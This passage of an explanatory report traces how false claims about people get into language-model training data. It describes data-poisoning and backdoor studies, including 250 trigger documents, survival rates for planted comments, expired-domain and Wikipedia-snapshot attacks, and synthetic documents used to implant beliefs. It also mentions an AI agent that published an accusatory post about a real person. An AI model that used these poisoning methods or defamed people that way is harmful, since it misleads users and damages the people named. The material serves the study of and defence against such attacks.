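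The researchers compared what is public about each model's training data and suspect that the error came from Common Crawl. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger says the difference between GPT-3 and older models shows roughly when the error entered the training data. That is reasonable, but GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and a larger model can memorize a rare phrase that a smaller one doesn't. Outsiders can't check the training data because OpenAI has not released it.

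By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Most had authors from Iran, according to Retraction Watch's *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025). This fits a Farsi typo, or copying within one network, at least as well as it fits chatbots, which people use all over the world. It is therefore unclear whether chatbots wrote the phrase into the papers, which would complete the loop with step 6. Fraud investigators call such a phrase a fingerprint because it suggests that a paper mill, a business that sells fake research papers, was involved (Retraction Watch, 2025). One of these investigators, Magazinov, thought that an AI model might have picked up the phrase from a 1959 article and that a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the model's text.

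When the phrase created by the scanning error appeared in one paper, Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, at first said it was "content" with the wording and explained what it meant. The paper's senior author was also an Elsevier editor. Magazinov mocked Elsevier's explanation for implying that bacterial cellulose is a "vegetative structure", according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The publisher later issued a correction.

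Removing the phrase is difficult even though everyone now agrees that it is nonsense. Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large companies can process, and developers keep their own selections from it secret. Copyright complaints have also hampered attempts to reconstruct some of those selections. A developer could filter out every page containing the phrase, but this would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), which discusses many such phrases, predicts that screening software will flag it and relies on a human to clear it. Correcting all 22 papers would not change models already trained on them.

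### Why odd words are easier to trace

A model that produces "vegetative electron microscopy" could have learned the phrase from only a few places. An accusation that a piano tuner kept parents' deposits is harder to trace. Thousands of pages describe tradespeople keeping deposits, and a model could compose the accusation from those without having read anything about Trask. Sites that copy an accusation also tend to reword it, whereas authors who copy a technical term usually leave it unchanged because they think it is correct.

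Distinctive names can work in the same way. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) repeatedly asked different models to invent an expert. One version of Claude named the expert Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time and, when asked for a pair, often added a Marcus Chen. The researchers then searched the web for these names and found the couple presented as volcano experts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, they found 1,655 papers attributed to two journals that don't exist. The papers gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo had registered almost all of them in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, even though Brzozowski and Chung had searched for the journal titles and not for her name.

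This is good evidence of step 6 on a large scale. An earlier study by Brzozowski and others examined models that developers had tuned on text written by Claude, and recovered the name of another imaginary expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, from their outputs. A made-up person had passed from one model's writing into other models' weights, although the developers had supplied the text directly, not through the web.

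A name like Elena Vasquez is weaker evidence than a nonsense phrase, because real people have that name. Brzozowski and Chung relied on the name combined with a field and an employer, and checked that no such person worked there. They don't discuss how a real Dr Vasquez is affected when a search for her work brings up dozens of fake papers.

### Matching an answer to its training text

OLMoTrace, the tool described earlier for searching an Olmo model's training text, uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the words that follow it. This lets the software look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matches for an answer, keeps the most unusual ones, and fetches up to ten documents for each. For most web documents it also gives the original address, so the investigator can see who published the text.

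Many of the matches are only loosely relevant. When Liu and colleagues had an expert rate the documents from an earlier version on a scale from 0 to 3, the top document for each answer averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. A worked example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match gives her name and date of birth, which appear on many pages. Another is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from a page about almost any singer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* claims that this process allows "attribution of memorised content", a stronger claim than any Liu and colleagues make for their tool.

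Rewording is a bigger problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on very short snippets but fell far behind a rival method on longer ones, because each new name broke the match into fragments that many documents share. A match to the trade directory's version of the accusation against Trask would break up in the same way if the model had reworded it.

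An investigator could avoid much of this by searching the corpus for "Odile Trask" rather than the wording of the answer. Her name is rare, like the nonsense phrase, so the search might return every document that mentions her. Suppose an Olmo model accuses her with web search off. If none of those documents contains the accusation, and a search for misspellings of her name also finds nothing, the model almost certainly made it up, which would be useful to know in a dispute about who was responsible. If one of them does contain it, the investigator has proved step 4 and probably has the address of the page. For someone with a common name, the search would return too many documents about different people to settle the question.

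Even then, the model might have invented the same accusation without that document. "Fact tracing" is the search for the training examples that cause a model to state something. *TRAK* (2023) describes a way to score fact-tracing methods. Researchers tune a model on a set of short texts, pick out the facts it gets right only after tuning, and check whether a method can find the texts that contain them. But Liu and colleagues write that estimating each document's influence takes too much computing power for a corpus of trillions of words.

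How often a word appears in training data doesn't reliably show how often a model will use it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, and 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". They could search the training data of one of the models, which was from the Olmo family. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories from the later phases of its training contained any of the words. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories but only about 53 times per million in those training stories, and less often still in published novels. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that later training steered the models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards a few safe stories, but they did not test this. An investigator who found just one page accusing Trask therefore couldn't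 dismiss it as too rare to matter.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could run the same kind of search on their own models, since OLMoTrace works for any developer that has the full training data. Trask could not run it herself, so she would have to persuade the company to do it or ask a court to order it.

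## From a web comment to a training corpus

Searching a corpus for Trask's name can show that an accusation got in, but only after a developer has built the corpus. Estimating the likelihood beforehand requires measuring how much web text is lost between the page and the corpus. Graf and colleagues measured this for text that outsiders add to other people's pages, using a method called HALFLIFE that covers step 4, inclusion. Their main test case was reader comments, which strangers can post on many kinds of site.

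### Three factors

HALFLIFE multiplies three probabilities, one of which is the chance that outsiders can add text to a crawled page. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them.

Extraction software must then keep the comment. To measure how often it does without posting anything on real websites, Graf and colleagues replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers of their own. They then ran the extraction software that the developers of Olmo 3 had used for its training corpus, Dolma 3. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

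The last factor is the chance that the page passes Dolma 3's filters. The basic rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the English check 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what remained, so about 5.5% passed all three. Removing duplicates made no difference.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
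| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the basic rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English check | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, someone who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try about 192,000 pages. Graf and colleagues use 250 as their example because other researchers had found that many documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase.

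They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while the 0.067% is a share of the corpus itself. The pages with planted comments would therefore make up more than 0.13% of the corpus. They would reach that level only if somebody commented on every page that has comments, which nobody is likely to do.

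The filters score whole pages, so they mostly keep or drop a planted comment, such as a false remark under a long recipe, along with the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference from 5.5% significant. They also tested false and damaging statements about public figures. Rewording these over several rounds did not make them significantly more likely to pass the filters.

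Adverts, which load only after a page has opened, failed as a route into the training corpus. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on pages from the same snapshot. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose text does not become part of the page. A few slots put text on the page itself, but advertisers had written none of it.

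### What could move the estimate

Some of the omissions make 0.13% too high. A page can show comments without letting a stranger add one. In a larger count of pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter had forms that accepted comments without an account. If only those pages counted, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments before a crawler arrived, and a simulation on saved pages can't measure that.

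The choice of filters matters far more. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented sets of filters on the same text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent prose with deliberate errors. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found at least one error in about 70% of the documents. The filters for the DCLM corpus kept 0.1% of the text, those for FineWeb kept 13.0%, and those for C4 kept 50.8%.

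That is a five-hundredfold difference, but DCLM's filters kept only 0.2% of even ordinary crawled pages, so it does not show that they were good at catching errors. A rule about form caused most of the rejections of Poison Fountain text, and it rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. None of the three sets of filters removed a document because it was wrong.

Graf and colleagues tested only Dolma 3's filters, and commercial developers do not publish theirs. Those developers may also run their own crawlers, which could visit different sites or revisit them more often than Common Crawl does. So 0.13% is a reasonable estimate for one open corpus, but the figure for the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini could be many times higher or lower, and outsiders cannot tell which.

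### A page on the agent's own site

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, had its own website, so it did not need to post in anyone's comment section. For a page that Common Crawl has already collected, the first factor no longer applies, which leaves a survival rate of 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 6,300 pages. This is only an illustration, because Graf and colleagues measured both survival rates on pages with comments, and an agent's blog post is a different kind of page.

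The true rate for a blog post in English could well be higher. Extraction software is designed to keep a page's main text, so it should lose fewer posts than comments. The English check also removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, and presumably most of those were in other languages. Without that loss, the 4% rate would be about 10%.

For a single accusation, the number of copies matters more than these refinements. Suppose the agent's post about Trask and the versions on the trade directory and two review sites each have a 4% chance of entering the corpus. If the chances are independent, at least one of the four has a 15% chance of getting in. With thirty reworded copies, the figure is about 70%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since similar directories tend to pass or fail the same filters. That would lower both figures, but copying can still make inclusion likely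 even when each page has a small chance.

All of this assumes that a crawler has found the page. HALFLIFE does not estimate how often that happens because it sampled pages already in Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence from eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving machine-generated text to crawlers. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them and no generated text from the other five. One of the five blocked AI crawlers, another loaded its text only in a browser, and a third did not appear in Common Crawl. The three sites with stored documents were all run by creators of the tools that serve such text, so Common Crawl might be less likely to store text from an obscure blog.

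Zhang and colleagues found one generated page in FineWeb, a training corpus. The page came from a tarpit, a site that wastes crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Two 2025 crawls had captured 36 pages of the maze, and the one page turned up in a search of the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and its timestamp matches Common Crawl's capture to the second.

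This is the best direct evidence of step 4 for machine-generated text, because the researchers could follow one page from a live site to a corpus that anyone can download. One page in 36 is close to the 3% they had predicted by running the archived pages through their copy of FineWeb's filters. But one page is too few to confirm a rate. The page also makes no sensible claim about anybody, and nobody has shown that a model learned anything from it.

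### When a model rewrites the page

Some developers have a language model rewrite noisy web pages as cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text, using pages that had passed every filter. They split each page into paragraphs and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

Some of the planted passages claimed that one company was better than a rival, for example that Citroen's cars were more comfortable than Renault's. These opinion claims survived the rewriting in 65.3% of 300 documents. Cruder kinds of poison rarely survived. Strings of random characters remained in 1.2% of documents, and passages that repeated a question word for word remained in 1.0%. In a further test, 70% of harmful answers survived, but only 6.7% of the trigger phrases attached to them did.

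If a developer trained only on the rewritten versions, the estimate for opinion claims in comments would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%, a small improvement. Rewriting could also make a surviving claim more harmful, because a paraphrase in the style of an encyclopedia removes the angry tone or odd phrasing that might have made a reader doubt the original. A developer who kept both versions would train the model on two wordings of the same claim, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, varied wording allowed models to answer questions about a person.

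Graf and colleagues used preferences between companies, so their test doesn't show how a model would handle claims about people in Trask's position. A model might be more reluctant to paraphrase an accusation of theft against a named person. But the instruction was only to paraphrase the paragraph, and a model can do that without checking whether the accusation is true.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

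Much of the earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was realistic and described two ways to alter one.

One attack depended on expired website names. Several large collections of captioned images contained only the captions and the images' web addresses, so each user had to download the images. When a listed site's registration lapsed, anyone could buy the name and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the names and served no images from them. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

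These collections were mostly for training image models, and a buyer could not change the captions, so the result is only weak evidence about written accusations. It is more relevant to false claims about people in the case of three older collections, which paired photographs of faces with names. A buyer could have put a stranger's face under a celebrity's name.

The other method applied to text. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of every article. If a false edit is present when a snapshot copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues found the timing of the snapshots predictable. They made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of past edits to estimate, conservatively, that false edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In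 other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They expected blocks and limits on editing to prevent anyone from reaching these levels.

An ordinary hoax could also end up in a snapshot by luck. Shane Fitzgerald's invented quotation stayed in the article on Maurice Jarre for 25 hours, and any snapshot that copied the article during that time would have preserved it. The words "And Joe Streater" stayed in the article on the Boston College scandal for six years, so dozens of snapshots could have included them.

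Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain method, but found none. In one collection, the only site that fitted the pattern belonged to a domain speculator and was showing adverts.

The makers of six of the collections have since published a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image, and the most popular download program can now reject images that do not match. Three collections released after the first version of the paper still lacked hashes. Strict checking also rejects harmless images, because website owners often resize or re-save their pictures. In one collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

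Carlini and colleagues also told Wikimedia about the snapshot problem and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that editors could remove vandalism from it. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the procedure. The weakness probably matters less now, because Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of training data. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, while all of Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. One figure counts words and the other counts documents, but the decline is clearly very large.

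Common Crawl is harder to protect than either. It has no trusted original to compare a page against and no editors to notice a bad change. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only material that appears on many different websites. That might work against a lone attacker with a few pages, but it would make laundering worse because it favors claims that have been repeated. For example, four sites carry the accusation against Trask and none carries a denial.

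### How much of the crawled web AI now writes

Comments and planted pages are a small part of the machine-written text that reaches crawlers. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages in the latest snapshot. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

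Programs that detect AI text flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so Visokay and colleagues estimated both error rates and corrected for them. Very little text in crawls from before 2022 came from a language model, so they treated nearly every page flagged in those years as a false alarm. They estimated how much AI text the detectors missed by using collections of text whose origin was known. The correction is weakest for other languages, where their main detector caught only 36% of the AI text in the one collection available.

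In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026. That is much lower than the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues reported for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, on Common Crawl pages.

The gap is partly because Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for missed text. They also seem to have used a more cautious detection setting. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, while the setting used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. A cautious setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, so 10% is probably too low. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, which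 is a more useful figure than 10% for judging the new text that crawlers will collect.

AI text is most common on sites with low PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by PageRank and found that AI had written or edited text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest. The lowest tiers include a dog-walking service, a hair salon and a roofing contractor, and a piano tuner's business listing would fit there too. So AI text is most common on the sites that have the most information about private tradespeople. Government and university sites had AI text on only about 6% of pages.

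AI text that makes up a quarter of the pages in a crawl could be a smaller share of a training corpus, because filters might remove it more often than human text. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. It looked for sites that consist mostly of machine-written prose, and counted only pages that passed a quality filter from an earlier version of Dolma. Such sites made up 20.9% of those that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The researchers dated each site by its earliest sampled page, so these figures describe new sites better than the web as a whole.

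They treat 20.9% as a minimum because their detector often misses text from the newest models. In September 2026 they made 67 test sites with a commercial website builder, and the detector recognised none of them. Their figures peaked at 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and then dipped. They suspect the dip reflects better-disguised text, not a return to human writing.

Some of these sites hide who is responsible for them. *DeGenTWeb* describes a group of 18 sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, that shared one Google advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The author's name and portrait would not help an investigator trace a false claim on such a site to a real person.

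These percentages don't measure how much of the text is false. Many of the pages probably describe services such as plumbing accurately, and Visokay and colleagues' total includes paragraphs that people asked a chatbot to tidy up. The figures show only that crawlers now routinely collect machine-written pages, so a developer could not remove them all without losing a large share of the recent web.

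### Posts from Moltbook

These measurements largely exclude Moltbook, the social network for agents. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text because detectors are unreliable on short passages. They also say their results do not apply to social platforms. Nobody seems to have measured how much of Moltbook is in any crawl.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments on Moltbook between the site's first post on 28 January and the end of July 2026. This is very little text compared with a training corpus. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents left after removing duplicates. If every Moltbook post were a separate document among those, the site would account for about 0.03% of them, half of Wikipedia's share.

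Agents' posts can also reach training data without a crawler, because researchers have published bulk copies. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a copy with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) describe another, with 2.6 million posts from 175,886 agents. They released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse.

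Researchers made these copies to study how agents behave, and there is no sign that a developer has trained a general-purpose model on them. If one did, HALFLIFE's first two factors would no longer apply, since the posts are already collected and in plain text. Removing a post from Moltbook would not remove it from copies people have already downloaded. The collection on Hugging Face has a field that marks deleted posts, so a developer could filter out posts deleted by the time the researchers last checked, but not those deleted later.

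## How much false text it takes to change what a model says

A false claim that reaches a training corpus is usually in one document, or a handful, among billions. Whether a model learns it depends partly on the amount of false text, which researchers report as a number of documents or as a share of the training text. Across the main experiments, the amounts of planted text that had an effect range from about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100 million. The range is wide mainly because the researchers were trying to produce different results, such as gibberish, a detail from a biography or a preference for one car maker over another. None of them planted a false accusation against a real private person.

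### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

The figure of 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues used as an attacker's target, comes from an experiment with backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted a model that writes normally until the trigger appears in the prompt and then produces gibberish.

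A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents' share of the training data hardly mattered in this experiment. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, which becomes harder to supply as the training data grows.

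Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switches a model from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, with a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This does not mean that 250 posts would make a model repeat the accusation against Odile Trask. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text trains the model to continue it differently. All 250 documents train the same simple rule, the attack succeeds if the model outputs any nonsense, and the tester types the exact phrase. To repeat a false accusation, the model has to produce one particular claim in answer to questions that people word in different ways, often despite conflicting text on the same subject. The poisoned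 documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain as much text as 8,400 comments of 50 tokens each.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive instruction tuning after pretraining. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

Trask's name resembles a trigger because it is rare, there is little other text about her, and anyone asking about her will type it. So 250 posts that all follow her name with the same accusation might have more effect than 250 posts about a celebrity. But nobody has tested this, and the model would still have to state a specific accusation in a normal answer, after further training that changed how it answers questions.

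### Preferences and false facts planted in pretraining

In an older experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted claims that need no trigger. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The planted text took one side in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, for example that HP printers are better than Epson's and that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. The researchers then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, first on good responses and then on pairs of better and worse ones.

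After the later training phases, the poisoned models still tended to favour the planted claims when asked questions that the planted text had not included. One generated the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, along with false areas for both states. This was the first good evidence that a falsehood from pretraining can outlast later training, even when the right answer is common on the web.

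The amount of planted text was very large, though, at 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons if they shared it equally. Zhang and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001%, but only for a trigger that produces gibberish. Their planted text also imitated conversations between a user and an AI assistant, which an accusation on a blog would not do.

Graf and colleagues tested smaller doses and more natural text in 2026. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the company it was trained to prefer than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

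In the largest model, a dose of 0.1% raised the score by 19.0 points before instruction tuning and by 2.6 points after it. A dose of 0.001% raised it by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 after. The increases that remained after tuning may be mostly noise, because the dose in between left a larger one (3.3 points) than the highest dose did, and changing one or two answers among the 60 test comparisons would shift the score by about 2.6 points. More of the effect remained in smaller models. In the smallest, the highest dose raised the score by 18.6 points before tuning and 7.4 after.

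The format of the planted text also mattered. Some of it had labels marking a question and an answer, and some had no labels. Before tuning, the unlabelled text worked about as well as the labelled text. After tuning, the largest model trained on unlabelled text scored 0.3 points below a clean model, so the effect had gone. A false post on a review site would normally be unlabelled too.

This is encouraging, but I would not be too reassured by it on Trask's behalf.

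These models are all very small by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues found more lasting effects in models of up to 7 billion weights that were tuned differently. Tuning may also be especially good at reducing a model's preference for one company over another, because developers train assistants to give balanced comparisons. But the tuning text is unlikely to include anything about a particular piano tuner that would counter an accusation.

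### Counting documents or measuring the share

The amount of text an attacker would need depends heavily on whether the threshold is a fixed count or a share of the training data. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens. That is 200,000 comments of 50 tokens each, roughly the length of those that Graf and colleagues planted in saved pages. If only 0.13% of attempts succeed, as they estimated for comments, the attacker would have to try about 150 million pages.

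But their largest model trained on only about 52 billion tokens, so the 0.001% dose that changed its preferences was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. For the same effect, the trillion-token model would need 200,000 comments if the effect depends on their share of the training data, but only 10,000 if it depends on their number.

Studies disagree on whether adding clean text weakens the effect of a fixed number of false documents. Souly and colleagues gave some models of the same size half or double the usual amount of clean text, and the backdoor worked about equally well. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of an invented biography left a weaker memory when the corpus held 500 billion tokens than when it held 100 billion. The results may differ because 250 documents pushed Souly's gibberish measure far past the level that counted as success, so a modest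 weakening would not have shown. Another possible reason is that a biography, unlike a trigger phrase, shares its names, towns and jobs with a great deal of other text.

The results from Graf and colleagues are just as mixed. They gave larger models more text, so some pairs of runs contained similar amounts of poison in corpora of very different sizes. The 65-million-weight model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. Before tuning, their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points despite the tenfold difference in share, which favours the count of poisoned tokens as the explanation. However, the score of the 150-million-weight model at 0.01% (600,000 poisoned tokens) rose by 16.0 points, while that of the 1.3-billion-weight model at 0.001% (520,000) rose by only 11.2, which favours the share.

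A larger corpus therefore probably gives some protection against ordinary false claims, but less than its size suggests. Developers also tend to train larger models on larger corpora, and Wei and colleagues found that their larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it.

### Recalling a detail and believing a claim

A model can memorise a biography from very little text. Wei and colleagues found that 16 copies were enough for a model to complete a biography when the prompt contained most of it. The texts they inserted averaged about 100 tokens, so 16 copies came to roughly 1,600 tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. A model could recall one fact from a biography and fail on another, and recall differed between occupations, email addresses and identification numbers. The researchers also inserted cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which contain details about the people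 involved, and recall again depended on how much of the document the prompt contained.

Making a model treat a claim as true takes much more false text. Safety researchers sometimes do this deliberately, for example to make a model act as if nobody is testing it. They have another model write thousands of documents that present the false claim as true, then fine-tune the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One of the 24 false claims they used was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

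"Belief" here means that a model uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. Models typically began to adopt the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. After training on the full 40,000 documents, they used most of the facts in practical tasks and defended them over several rounds of argument. They usually maintained them even when told in the prompt that they had just been trained on something false.

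These numbers are a poor guide to how many web pages it would take to make a model repeat an accusation. The planted documents made up about half of the fine-tuning text, and the model had already been through instruction tuning, so no later training phase could weaken what it learned. In pretraining, the same documents would be a tiny fraction of the text, and the instruction tuning that follows could weaken their effect.

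Slocum and colleagues rewrote their training documents so that the claims came from famous people and institutions, from invented ones or from nobody in particular, and found that this made no difference. Documents worked better when they stated the false fact directly and agreed with one another. *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, by contrast, found that a claim's apparent source strongly affected whether systems accepted it from material they had retrieved. Laundering a claim through a respectable source may therefore help it more in live answers than in training, where several obscure sites that agree may have as much effect as a newspaper.

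Plausibility mattered too. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were fragile, but beliefs about recent events that the model had no earlier information on were very hard to tell from real knowledge. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a smaller model's internal activity. It caught most of the planted falsehoods but none of those about recent events. An accusation against an obscure piano tuner is similar to a false claim about a recent event, because it is easy to believe and nothing in the corpus contradicts it.

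Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared false facts learned in training with false facts supplied in a prompt. They fine-tuned 25 models with 8 billion weights, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. When the original model repeated a false fact from its prompt, it almost always mentioned the source. The fine-tuned models usually stated the fact without attributing it to a source. They also stuck to it more often than the original model did when a user objected that authoritative sources disagreed. A claim learned in training therefore loses its source almost automatically, because the prompt contains no document for the model to cite.

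### When false answers do not lead to false decisions

A model that gives a false answer doesn't necessarily act on it. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) fine-tuned eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each targeted country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

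The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A board the model can't see lists eight cities, including the country's real capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with poisoned models than with models trained on true statements.

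The rule can correct one wrong answer, which hides some of the damage, but the gap appears before the rule applies. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with about 28% for clean models. It favoured the true capital on most boards, even though it completed the sentence wrongly every time. The most likely reason is that the direct test closely resembled the training sentences, while the game required the model to use the fact in another form.

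Checking direct answers can also miss damage. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for some countries, but those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the result changed from the true capital to the false one. Models also made more mistakes that had no obvious connection to the planted answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemma model fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. A hiring assistant could therefore deny that a school had dismissed Trask and still rank her lower because of the accusation, although no experiment has shown this for a person.

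In the runs for which Tian and Rizoiu give the figure, false statements made up about 35% of the text, which is an extreme share. A separate test used a smaller share of false text and a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, some of whom received only cautions, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

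Tian and Rizoiu put 100 short passages from such posts into the training text of a small model, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. They asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The false arrest story appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to questions that didn't mention arson. The result varied a lot between the three training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12, and the experiment tested only one family of claims.

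Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the number 183; others put the number of arrests at 13 or 133. To find out which part of the text led the model to repeat the story, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When passages mentioned arrests for arson but gave the correct number, 24, the model still repeated the story in 58.3% of answers. It never did so when passages gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly.

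This matters for checking what a model has learned about a person. A model might lose the year and the deposits from the story about Trask but still describe her as the tuner a school got rid of. A search of its answers for "2019" would miss that description. The finding also shows that a slanted claim can spread even when its figures are right, as both percentages were in the hypocrisy charge against Shambaugh.

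A model can also keep a wrong idea of how large a number is after it stops repeating the exact figure. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. Between an early and a late point in training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 became 133. The false posts explain only part of this, because models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and got 68 of 96 wrong.

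### Whether true text repairs the damage

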